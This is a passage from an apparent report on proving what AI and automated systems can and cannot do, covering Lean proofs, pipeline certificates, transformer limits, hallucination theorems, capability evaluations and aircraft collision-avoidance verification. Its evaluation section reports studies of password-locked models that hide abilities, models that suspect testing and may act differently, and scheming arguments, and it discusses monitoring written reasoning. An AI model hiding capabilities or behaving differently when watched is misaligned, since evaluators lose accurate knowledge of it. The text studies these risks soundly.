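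The zeta function adds no safety either. The April preprint justifies its use by citing properties that make the matrix calculations well defined, such as the zeros being real, distinct numbers in a fixed order. The whole numbers from 1 to 50 have these properties too. *H2E* adds, correctly, that an attacker cannot alter the zeros, but an attacker could change the score by altering the camera image or the text from which the two models calculate their lists.

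Several of the preprints also claim to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on one particular line. A proof would have no bearing on whether an action is safe, because the location of the zeros doesn't affect how much oxygen a crew needs or how much money a bank should hold in reserve.

Morales Aguilera applies the same threshold to simulated football matches, financial signals and hurricane detection, where mistakes have very different consequences. In the hurricane example, the gate stopped the process because sensor noise obscured the storm. If nobody else is watching the weather, stopping could leave a town without a warning. Shutting down the program that regulates a spacecraft's oxygen could also be more dangerous than a slightly wrong valve setting.

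Other versions of H2E add more scores. Thinkers360's *The Engineering of Certainty H2E Geometric Governance* describes three that are supposed to validate one another. One measures distance on a curved mathematical space chosen in advance. Unlike the other surfaces in this section, that space does not come from data about familiar or safe cases. Agreement among the scores would be evidence of safety only if testing had linked each score to safe outcomes.

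As evidence for that connection, *H2E* reports no safety violations in more than 500 decision cycles of the oxygen system, and it acknowledges that all its tests were simulations. If a violation means an action that went ahead with a score below the threshold, the gate's rule guarantees there will be none. If it means a harmful outcome, and the cycles were independent samples of realistic conditions, 500 cycles without a violation show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6% per decision. A controller that acts once a minute could fail eight times a day and stay within that bound.

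## Proving that a system can do something, and that it cannot

The 500 cycles of the simulated oxygen system show how it behaved in conditions its tester chose. To show that a system can do something, however, people may look for the conditions that suit it best. Let s(e) be the chance that the system completes a task under elicitation e, which covers the prompt, tools, number of attempts and any further training. "The system can do the task" means that s(e) is at least some chosen level q for at least one e, and "the system cannot do the task" means that s(e) is below q for every e.

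Both claims are uninformative without limits on q and e. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write any given 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts, so it "can" write anything. Enough further training can also turn a weak model into a strong one. A useful claim of inability therefore states a budget. An example is the claim that nobody with ordinary access and $10,000 to spend can make the model succeed more than once in 100 attempts.

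One checked success proves only that s(e) is above zero. A success is stronger evidence of ability when luck and copying are unlikely explanations. A right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence, because a guess would be right a quarter of the time. A long, valid proof of a previously unproved theorem is hard to explain by either luck or copying.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

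AI systems produced many such proofs in autumn 2026, including the 3-SAT algorithms described earlier. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard fast method achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. OpenAI also gave a committee of five outside experts a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

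All these results have versions in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians had already produced such proofs of famous results, including the four-colour theorem. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a reader doesn't have to trust the AI system that found it.

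The reader still has to check what a Lean proof assumes, because Lean lets authors fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. A single command lists everything a theorem depends on, so both are easy to detect. A bug in the kernel would be harder to notice, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that bug and counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post calls Lean code an important signal but advises readers to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. As of mid-November, nobody had run such tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

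The hardest thing to check is the meaning of the theorem. Lean's main library defines 1/0 as 0 so that users don't have to treat division by zero as a special case. The statement "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics. The kernel correctly accepts it because it follows from the definitions. Only someone who knows those definitions can tell that the theorem does not mean what it appears to mean.

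In early November, the committee was comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code for the Yang–Mills proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It withheld OpenAI's materials from the public during this check. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their view, a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Checking this took physicists and mathematicians several weeks.

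### From a theorem to a skill

A published proof leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and Lean rejects the failures automatically. To calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 722 papers, someone would need to know how many problems the system attempted and how its developers chose them.

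The same s(e) can make a system dangerous for one task and useless for another, because a low success rate is less of an obstacle when success is easy to recognise. A burglar whose machine guesses safe combinations needs only one that works, and can check each guess immediately by trying the door. Someone who asks for a diagnosis and cannot judge the reply gains nothing from a system that is right once in 1,000 attempts.

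Skill in mathematics also does not transfer evenly to other work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculates separate benchmark indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

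The difference is larger on tasks without an automatic checker. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

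A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

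These results show that the systems fell short with the prompts and tools Epoch AI used, but they don't prove that the systems cannot do the work. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month. An average score also may not show how close the work is to being usable. A report that meets 82% of the requirements may need only ten minutes of editing, or it may have the wrong main finding and be worthless.

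### Certificates for the steps around a language model

Most uses of language models have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but parts of them can be checked in similar ways. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies the ordinary programs that surround a model, but not the model itself. In a pipeline, these programs form a chain of steps that might fetch documents, pass them to the model and act on its reply. Each certified step comes with a proof that Lean can check.

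In one of Koomullil's examples, a clinical tool breaks a recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support for them. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range. The official drug label, which the tool retrieved, contradicts this claim, but a score that counts only support cannot show the contradiction. Koomullil's system instead records whether the documents support each claim, contradict it, do both or do neither. It adds up the weights of the claims with evidence against them and withholds the answer if the total exceeds a limit. It can also drop those claims, log them and release the rest.

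Lean proves that the program applies this rule correctly. But a language model splits the answer into claims, and a model judges whether a passage contradicts one. Koomullil calls such unproved inputs oracles and lists five: which rewordings keep a sentence's meaning, which passages support or contradict a claim, how to split an answer, how much confidence each reasoning step deserves, and whether samples are independent. If the model fails to detect the contradiction in the drug label, the tool will release the dangerous recommendation with a valid certificate.

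Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, tested three types of certificate in small pilots:

| Step | What Lean can prove | What remains to trust | Pilot result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from documents | The weight of claims with evidence against them is within the limit | The splitting of the answer and the judgments about each claim | Caught every planted contradiction, with 6.4% false blocks |
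| Turning text into embeddings | Listed rewordings move the embedding by no more than a stated distance | That the rewordings keep the meaning | A condition for relying on the certificate held for 20–30% of short hostile queries and 98–100% of long paragraphs |
| Acting on files | Each action meets its written preconditions | That the preconditions rule out every harmful action | Blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, against 28% for a list of banned patterns |

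The simpler method for documents, which compares embeddings, caught every contradiction only at a false-block rate of 26.6%. This favours the new certificate, though Koomullil revised the hypotheses before the final run. The file test missed its target of blocking 95% of unsafe actions. A third got through with valid proofs because the written preconditions did not forbid them. The log of those actions showed which preconditions to extend, a practical advantage over a filter that fails without explanation.

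A further theorem combines the certificates of successive steps. Suppose step i tolerates a disturbance of up to mᵢ and multiplies any disturbance by at most gᵢ. The pipeline then tolerates an initial disturbance of up to the smallest value of mᵢ divided by the product of all earlier g's. If the first step has a margin of 0.2 and a multiplier of 3, and the second has a margin of 0.3, the limits are 0.2 and 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the pipeline tolerates 0.1. Lean has checked the two-step case, but the version for longer pipelines exists only as a specification.

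The file test also illustrates a claim of inability that does not depend on the model's skill. The model can only propose an action, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. If that program is the only route to the files and blocks the deletion of protected ones, no prompt or further training will enable the model to delete them. The argument depends on the list of protected files and on the absence of any other route, both of which engineers can inspect.

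### What a transformer cannot do in a single pass

Some limits come from the design of the model. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers that answer in a single pass through their layers, without first generating intermediate text. They proved that such a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC0 if its number of layers is fixed and its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

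TC0 is a class of problems that can be solved by certain circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The gates include a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the number of layers is fixed. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. The proof of the limit replaces each transformer layer with a fixed number of gate layers. This is possible because the sums, products and simple functions in a transformer are in TC0.

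These circuits seem unable to carry out a long series of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a list of instructions repeatedly rearranges five cups in a row, and the task is to find their final order. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this is one of the hardest problems in NC1, a class that includes TC0 and whose circuits may gain layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no single transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem at once for lists of every length.

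Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a standard assumption until AI refuted it. Even if they do differ, the theorem doesn't show that a given model will fail on a list of practical length. A model could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 instructions, and large models have many more than ten layers.

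Step-by-step reasoning removes the limit. If the model writes the new order of the cups after each instruction, the next pass can read that order and needs to apply only one more rearrangement. The number of dependent steps then grows with the length of the written reasoning. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that idealised transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. A model with a programming tool can rearrange the cups more easily, with a few lines of code.

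The theorem therefore limits one way of using the model. It might still help with safety if a dangerous task needed a long chain of dependent steps, because the model would then have to write down some of its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. The theorem doesn't show that the task needs more dependent steps than the model's layers allow, or that the monitor could understand what the model wrote, so a developer would have to show both.

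### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Two other theorems have led people to conclude that language models will always hallucinate. To hallucinate usually means to present false statements as fact, but each theorem uses its own definition.

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), represent the truth as a computable function f that assigns one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if it gives any other answer to at least one question. They consider any collection of models that a program can list one after another, and construct a truth that defeats them all:

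1. Put all possible questions in order.
2. Run the first n models on question n.
3. Define f for question n as an answer that none of those models gave.

The tenth model is then wrong about question 10 and every question after it. The proof is correct, but it defines the "truth", f, solely to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that a model must make mistakes about drug doses or capital cities. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer, so a model that declined every question could be counted as hallucinating every time.

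In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, which nobody can work out from other facts. The theorem applies to calibrated models, which are roughly those that give statements probabilities matching how often such statements occur. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear only once. By the Good-Turing statistical estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being new. A calibrated model will produce unfamiliar birthdays about as often, but nothing in its training data indicates which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of them will be false.

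The theorem turns this into a lower limit on the rate of false statements, after allowing for imperfect calibration and sampling error. It does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, or to facts that follow from rules, such as sums.

A system can avoid this limit by abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. It is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it is not designed to reproduce how often statements appear in ordinary text.

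The same paper argues that benchmarks discourage abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model always does best by guessing. An examiner could instead announce a confidence level t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 75% the deduction is 3 points, so a model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average for answering. This is positive only when p is above 75%.

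Abstaining can also make a system useless. A medical assistant can avoid false statements by replying "I don't know" to every question, but then it doesn't help patients, just as a near-zero dose of vancomycin keeps the concentration within its limit without treating the infection. A developer who promises a low rate of false answers should therefore also state how often the system answers.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

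No comparable theorem limits a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, so developers who claim that a model lacks this ability must rely on tests. They may give the model written questions, ask experts to try to get useful help from it, or compare how people perform with and without it. Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming also relied on test results.

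Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, so the case for releasing it could no longer depend on the model's inability and had to depend on safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

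The most direct evidence comes from trials with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus from genetic material. About four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

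A difference of one person does not show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so the models might have doubled the completion rate. The group with AI also did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit or show what the models of late 2026 would do.

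Requiring people to complete every task also makes a test insensitive to gradual improvement. Alpay and Alakkad (2026) analyse this effect for benchmarks in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. If an answer has ten independent parts and earns credit only when all ten are right, a system that gets each part right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% accuracy per part it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. In their benchmark, the all-or-nothing score stayed near zero until one model passed, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. A developer who watches only the all-or-nothing score may judge a model harmless shortly before the next version passes the test.

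Better elicitation can produce a similar jump without a new model. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it solved 78.7%. An evaluator who had seen only the first result would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not do better.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem with models whose abilities they already knew. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Training was less reliable without such demonstrations, which evaluators may lack if the model is better at the task than any available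 expert. These results are a good reason to include further training in tests for dangerous abilities, especially if the developer plans to release the weights, since anyone could then retrain the model.

A negative result is more convincing if the evaluators have tried hard to overturn it. Epoch AI tests AI agents on Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which they normally have to take notes and learn their own lessons. In a "max elicitation" setting, the agents still struggled after the evaluators gave them a strategy guide. Lack of strategic advice is therefore not the whole explanation, although some other kind of help might have worked. The UK AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models often suspect they are being tested, so they may behave differently in actual use.

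### Estimating what prompts can make a model do

Some researchers argue that sampling can certify both what a model can be made to do and what it cannot. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as a control process, in which the user's prompts are the inputs and a measurable feature of the reply, such as its length or formality, is the output. The reachable set for a given starting prompt contains every value of that feature that some series of later prompts can produce.

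Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, propose that regulators use estimates of this set. They write that the estimates certify "what a deployed model can and cannot be made to do", and that certificates of this kind hold independently of any particular distribution of prompts. The estimate works like this:

1. Divide the possible values of the feature into N ranges.
2. Choose a distribution of prompts and draw m conversations from it at random.
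3. Record every range that at least one conversation reaches.

If a conversation reaches a range with probability at least p, the chance that all m conversations miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The theorem requires m to be at least N and at least log(δ/N)/log(1 − p). The chance of missing a given range of this kind is then at most δ/N, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most δ. With ten ranges, p = 1% and δ = 5%, the evaluator needs 528 conversations.

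The method shows that the model can reach the recorded ranges, because at least one conversation reached each of them, but it does not show that other ranges are unreachable. By definition, a value is reachable if even one series of prompts produces it, whereas the theorem covers only ranges that random conversations reach with probability at least p. If one conversation in a million makes the model produce a dangerous reply, 528 conversations will miss it more than 99.9% of the time. Cheng and colleagues treat ranges less likely than p as negligible. Yet they also write that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, when the correct conclusion is that the sampled prompts rarely reach it.

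The formula is valid for any distribution of prompts. But like any statistical certificate, each result applies only to the distribution the evaluator used, and an attacker has no reason to use the same one.

In the main published example, researchers used feedback without examples to try to control how formal replies from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, were over five turns. The estimated controllable set covered barely half of the possible range, and Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that no permitted series of prompts can push the output into the region marked as unreachable. Rare prompts are one problem with this conclusion. Another is that the set includes only values reachable from at least 90% of starting prompts, so a value outside it might still be reachable from 80% of them.

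The result is useful to a company that wants to build a writing assistant, because it shows that ordinary feedback often fails to produce the requested style. To test for a dangerous output, an evaluator could replace the ordinary prompts with prompts generated by an automated attack. The same theorem would then bound how often that attack succeeds, but the bound would not cover a better attack designed later.

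## Certified systems in use, and the dispute over modelling the world

Proving that a machine will act safely in the physical world requires a mathematical description of that world. The verifier normally starts with a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and tries to show that S satisfies Φ whenever it operates in E. Most of the network proofs described earlier have no E, so they establish what a network outputs for a range of inputs but not how each output affects the next input.

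In a car with an automatic emergency brake, S includes the camera, the network that recognises objects, the braking controller and the car itself. E includes the road and everyone on it. Φ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Stating Φ for the whole car avoids the earlier difficulty of defining which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, but E is then difficult to specify. If E lets other drivers do anything physically possible, no car on a two-lane road will satisfy Φ, because an oncoming driver can always swerve at the last moment. If E assumes that drivers stay in their lanes, a proof may be possible, but it does not apply when one of them swerves.

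### Collision avoidance with the aircraft in motion

The ACAS Xu networks, which generate turn instructions for aircraft, show how much difference E can make. In this early prototype, 45 small networks replace a rule table a thousand times larger. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included 186 questions about these networks, each about a single output. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy all these properties and still steer its aircraft into a collision, because the result depends on a series of instructions, one per second, and on how the aircraft moves between them.

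Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every instruction at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A failure is a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. The method works backwards:

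1. Divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and the last instruction.
2. For each group, calculate which situations one second earlier could have led to it, and keep those in which the networks would have given the necessary instruction.
3. Repeat until no earlier situations remain, which proves that group unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In that case the system has let a normal encounter end in a near-collision.

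Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them, to keep the number of situations finite. They can then run the networks on every rounded input without analysing the weights, so the method works for networks of any size. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, but a failure can be replayed on the original version without it.

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same situations. In one, a fast intruder comes from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the system tells the slower aircraft to turn back into that path. In another, the instruction switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but lie at opposite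 ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, less than a fifth of the speed range the networks are meant to handle. They found a failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second. The proof checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at 1,100 feet per second, get 2,200 feet closer in that time. The danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran mention a standard way to close this gap, enlarging the sets of situations, but they did not apply it.

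Favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors, make the failures more convincing and the proof of safety less convincing. Designers need to correct a system that steers into an intruder's path even with perfect sensors, however good the real ones are, whereas a system that is safe under that assumption may still fail in use because its sensors are imperfect.

Simulation had given a more reassuring picture. Developers originally evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size under their own assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 failures, or one in 88,000 encounters. When their altitudes were converging, it contained 0.07 on average, so most batches would have found nothing. In the 150 million simulations at the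 same altitude, no aircraft that failed was flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 882. (These encounters were spread evenly over the operating range, so the rates are not those of real traffic.)

Simulation studies and proofs also address different outcomes. A system can prevent far more collisions than it causes and still cause some, as in the encounter with the intruder from behind. A regulator might reasonably approve such a system, even though it could not be proved collision-free.

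### Guarantees without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, obtained guarantees that hold for any length of time. One of their examples is a car that follows another car:

1. An engineer writes an envelope, which is a rule stating the actions allowed in each situation. A car that is closing on the one ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to avoid a crash. The envelope allows any acceleration that will leave enough room to brake at the next decision.
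2. A proof in a logic designed for moving systems shows that a car that stays within the envelope never crashes, however long the trip.
3. Software turns the envelope into a property of a single network output.
4. A verifier checks that the network chooses an allowed action in every situation from which the car can still brake in time.

The guarantee then applies to the network, and the verifier never has to calculate how the car moves. But the property contains squares of speeds, which standard verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues approximate the property with linear pieces and check any apparent failure against the exact version.

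Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that issue climb and descend instructions to aircraft. There are eight, one for each previous instruction other than "clear of conflict". For intruders in level flight, they proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. For each of the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one example, a network changes the instruction from climb to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

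Even the two safe networks failed in some encounters with an intruder that was climbing or descending. The proofs also omit the output "clear of conflict", so they do not cover cases where a network fails to give a warning when it should.

In another test, a network that steered an airship through wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its operating range. The danger came from unlikely gusts, which ordinary trials had not revealed.

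A complete list of failure regions is useful even when the proof fails. Engineers can retrain the network for those regions, or hand control there to a simpler component they trust. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers using this kind of backup, called a safety net, to certify neural networks. The aircraft would need to recognise reliably when it had entered a failure region, which again depends on its sensors.

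### The patient in the vancomycin proof

In Vancomycert, the drug-delivery study from the first section, the environment is a patient's body, which Sirman and colleagues describe with three constants: the rate at which the gut absorbs the drug, the rate at which the body eliminates it, and the volume through which it spreads. The proof works for different values, but someone must supply them before the verifier runs, so a hospital would have to estimate the constants and run the verifier again for each patient.

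The guarantee may not hold if the volume estimate is wrong, because the rise in concentration after a dose is inversely proportional to the volume. If the true volume is 20% smaller than the estimate, each dose raises the concentration 25% more than the proof assumes, so a dose meant to add at most 10 units could add 12.5. The simulation that produced the training data lets the volume vary with age and weight, but the proof treats it as fixed because the variation would make the property nonlinear and too complex for the solver.

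The Rocq theorem also leaves out any vancomycin already in the blood when treatment begins. Suppose the limit is 40 units and a patient arrives with 30. The first dose may add 10. By the next dose, perhaps 15 of the original units and 6 of the new ones remain. The theorem includes only the 6, so it would permit a dose that adds 34, and the true concentration could approach 55. A real controller would receive the measured total of 21 and add at most 19, so the reasoning behind the proof does protect this patient, but the theorem itself does not cover the case. Adding a term for the initial drug would probably be easy.

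The network learned from 50 simulated patients whom a simple rule had dosed for 24 days. Doctors' results with vancomycin leave room for improvement. Sirman and colleagues cite a finding that the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients in clinical practice. A proved upper limit could reduce that figure, but a trial comparing the network with doctors would also have to count untreated infections.

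### Bugs in verified software

Conventional software has a longer record of problems found after a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research programs and found 16. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost or a machine crashes.

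| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the verifier accept an incorrect program |
| Specification and its test cases | 2 | The specification did not forbid carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

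Some of the bugs were serious. In one program, a client could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, making the server return the wrong data for other requests. Another program's algorithm was correct under its model of the environment, which assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a method of communication that can lose or repeat messages. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically amounted to a few hundred lines, in programs of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

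The absence of bugs in the proved protocols is good evidence for verification, since such protocols are hard to get right and mature unverified programs have many bugs in their protocols. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objected that this is the wrong comparison and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues' counts are not enough to determine that, because nobody put the resources used for the proofs into testing a similar program.

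A study of compilers comes closer to a fair comparison. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a compiler bug can make a correct program behave incorrectly. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested mistranslated some valid programs without reporting an error.

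Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers, including CompCert, whose central stages have a machine-checked proof. They found six errors in its unproved front end, which reads the source code. One made a comparison return 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which let the compiler emit numbers too large for a 16-bit field. The assembler rejected those numbers, so no faulty program resulted. They also found a few crashes.

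Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, which optimise the program, compared with 49 in the same part of GCC and 75 in LLVM. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. The team then tested the early-2011 development version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. They ran the same tests on all the compilers, but the compilers did not cost the same to develop. Regehr, a member of the team, later returned to testing CompCert and described the alternative to testing as checking by hand that the formal models of the C language and the processor are right.

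These results suggest that the first premise of the argument from certificate to decision can be very secure, and that testers should concentrate on the parts outside the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

Errors in a specification are harder to find by testing, because the tests often contain the same errors. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) discusses misplaced trust boundaries, where a system trusts something it should not. Suppose a hospital pump accepts any command from inside the hospital's network, and its specification permits this. A proof will confirm that the pump rejects every command from outside the network, but an intruder inside the network can still change the dose.

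The article also warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, developers may weaken the specification until the proof goes through instead of fixing the program, and that this looks like ordinary engineering judgement. It recommends that organisations review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to the code. Writing a specification has the advantage of forcing people to state their trust boundaries earlier than they otherwise would.

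### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation has gone further than most industries in working out how to approve neural networks. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. Developers can offer formal methods as one kind of evidence. EASA also expects them to define the system's operating conditions, use data that represent those conditions, and record how they trained and tested the model. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of official requirements. A joint European and American standard for developing such systems, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft that year.

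In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a trial of formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. A little sensor noise should change the estimate only a little, and more wear should never lead to a longer estimate. Engineers can specify both properties without knowing the true remaining life of any bearing. As with robust image classifiers, neither property guarantees an accurate estimate, so the developer also needs test data from real bearings.

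ISO/IEC 24029 is the international standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys assessment methods, and its second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The standard helps a developer state and check a robustness property, but someone still has to decide how large a change the network must withstand in a particular product.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their life. Developers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions and protect the system against errors, faults and deliberate manipulation of its inputs. The Act does not require formal proof. As a medical device, a dosing controller like Vancomycert would probably count as high-risk. Aircraft come mostly under EASA's own rules.

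These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for requiring large amounts of documentation without testable standards of quality. They proposed three requirements: a description of the application precise enough to draw random samples from, a minimum performance derived from the risks, and a test on fresh random samples. The RoMA proposal described earlier responds to the same gap in the law, but Nessler and colleagues rely on ordinary sampling.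 In their view, a certification body should not keep one fixed test set, because information about it will eventually reach the people who train the models.

### Defining the conditions of use

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For an automatic train, the description might list kinds of weather, track, signal and obstacle. Such a list is enough to check whether a test set omits any of these conditions, but a failure rate also depends on how common each condition is, as it did with ordinary and hostile prompts.

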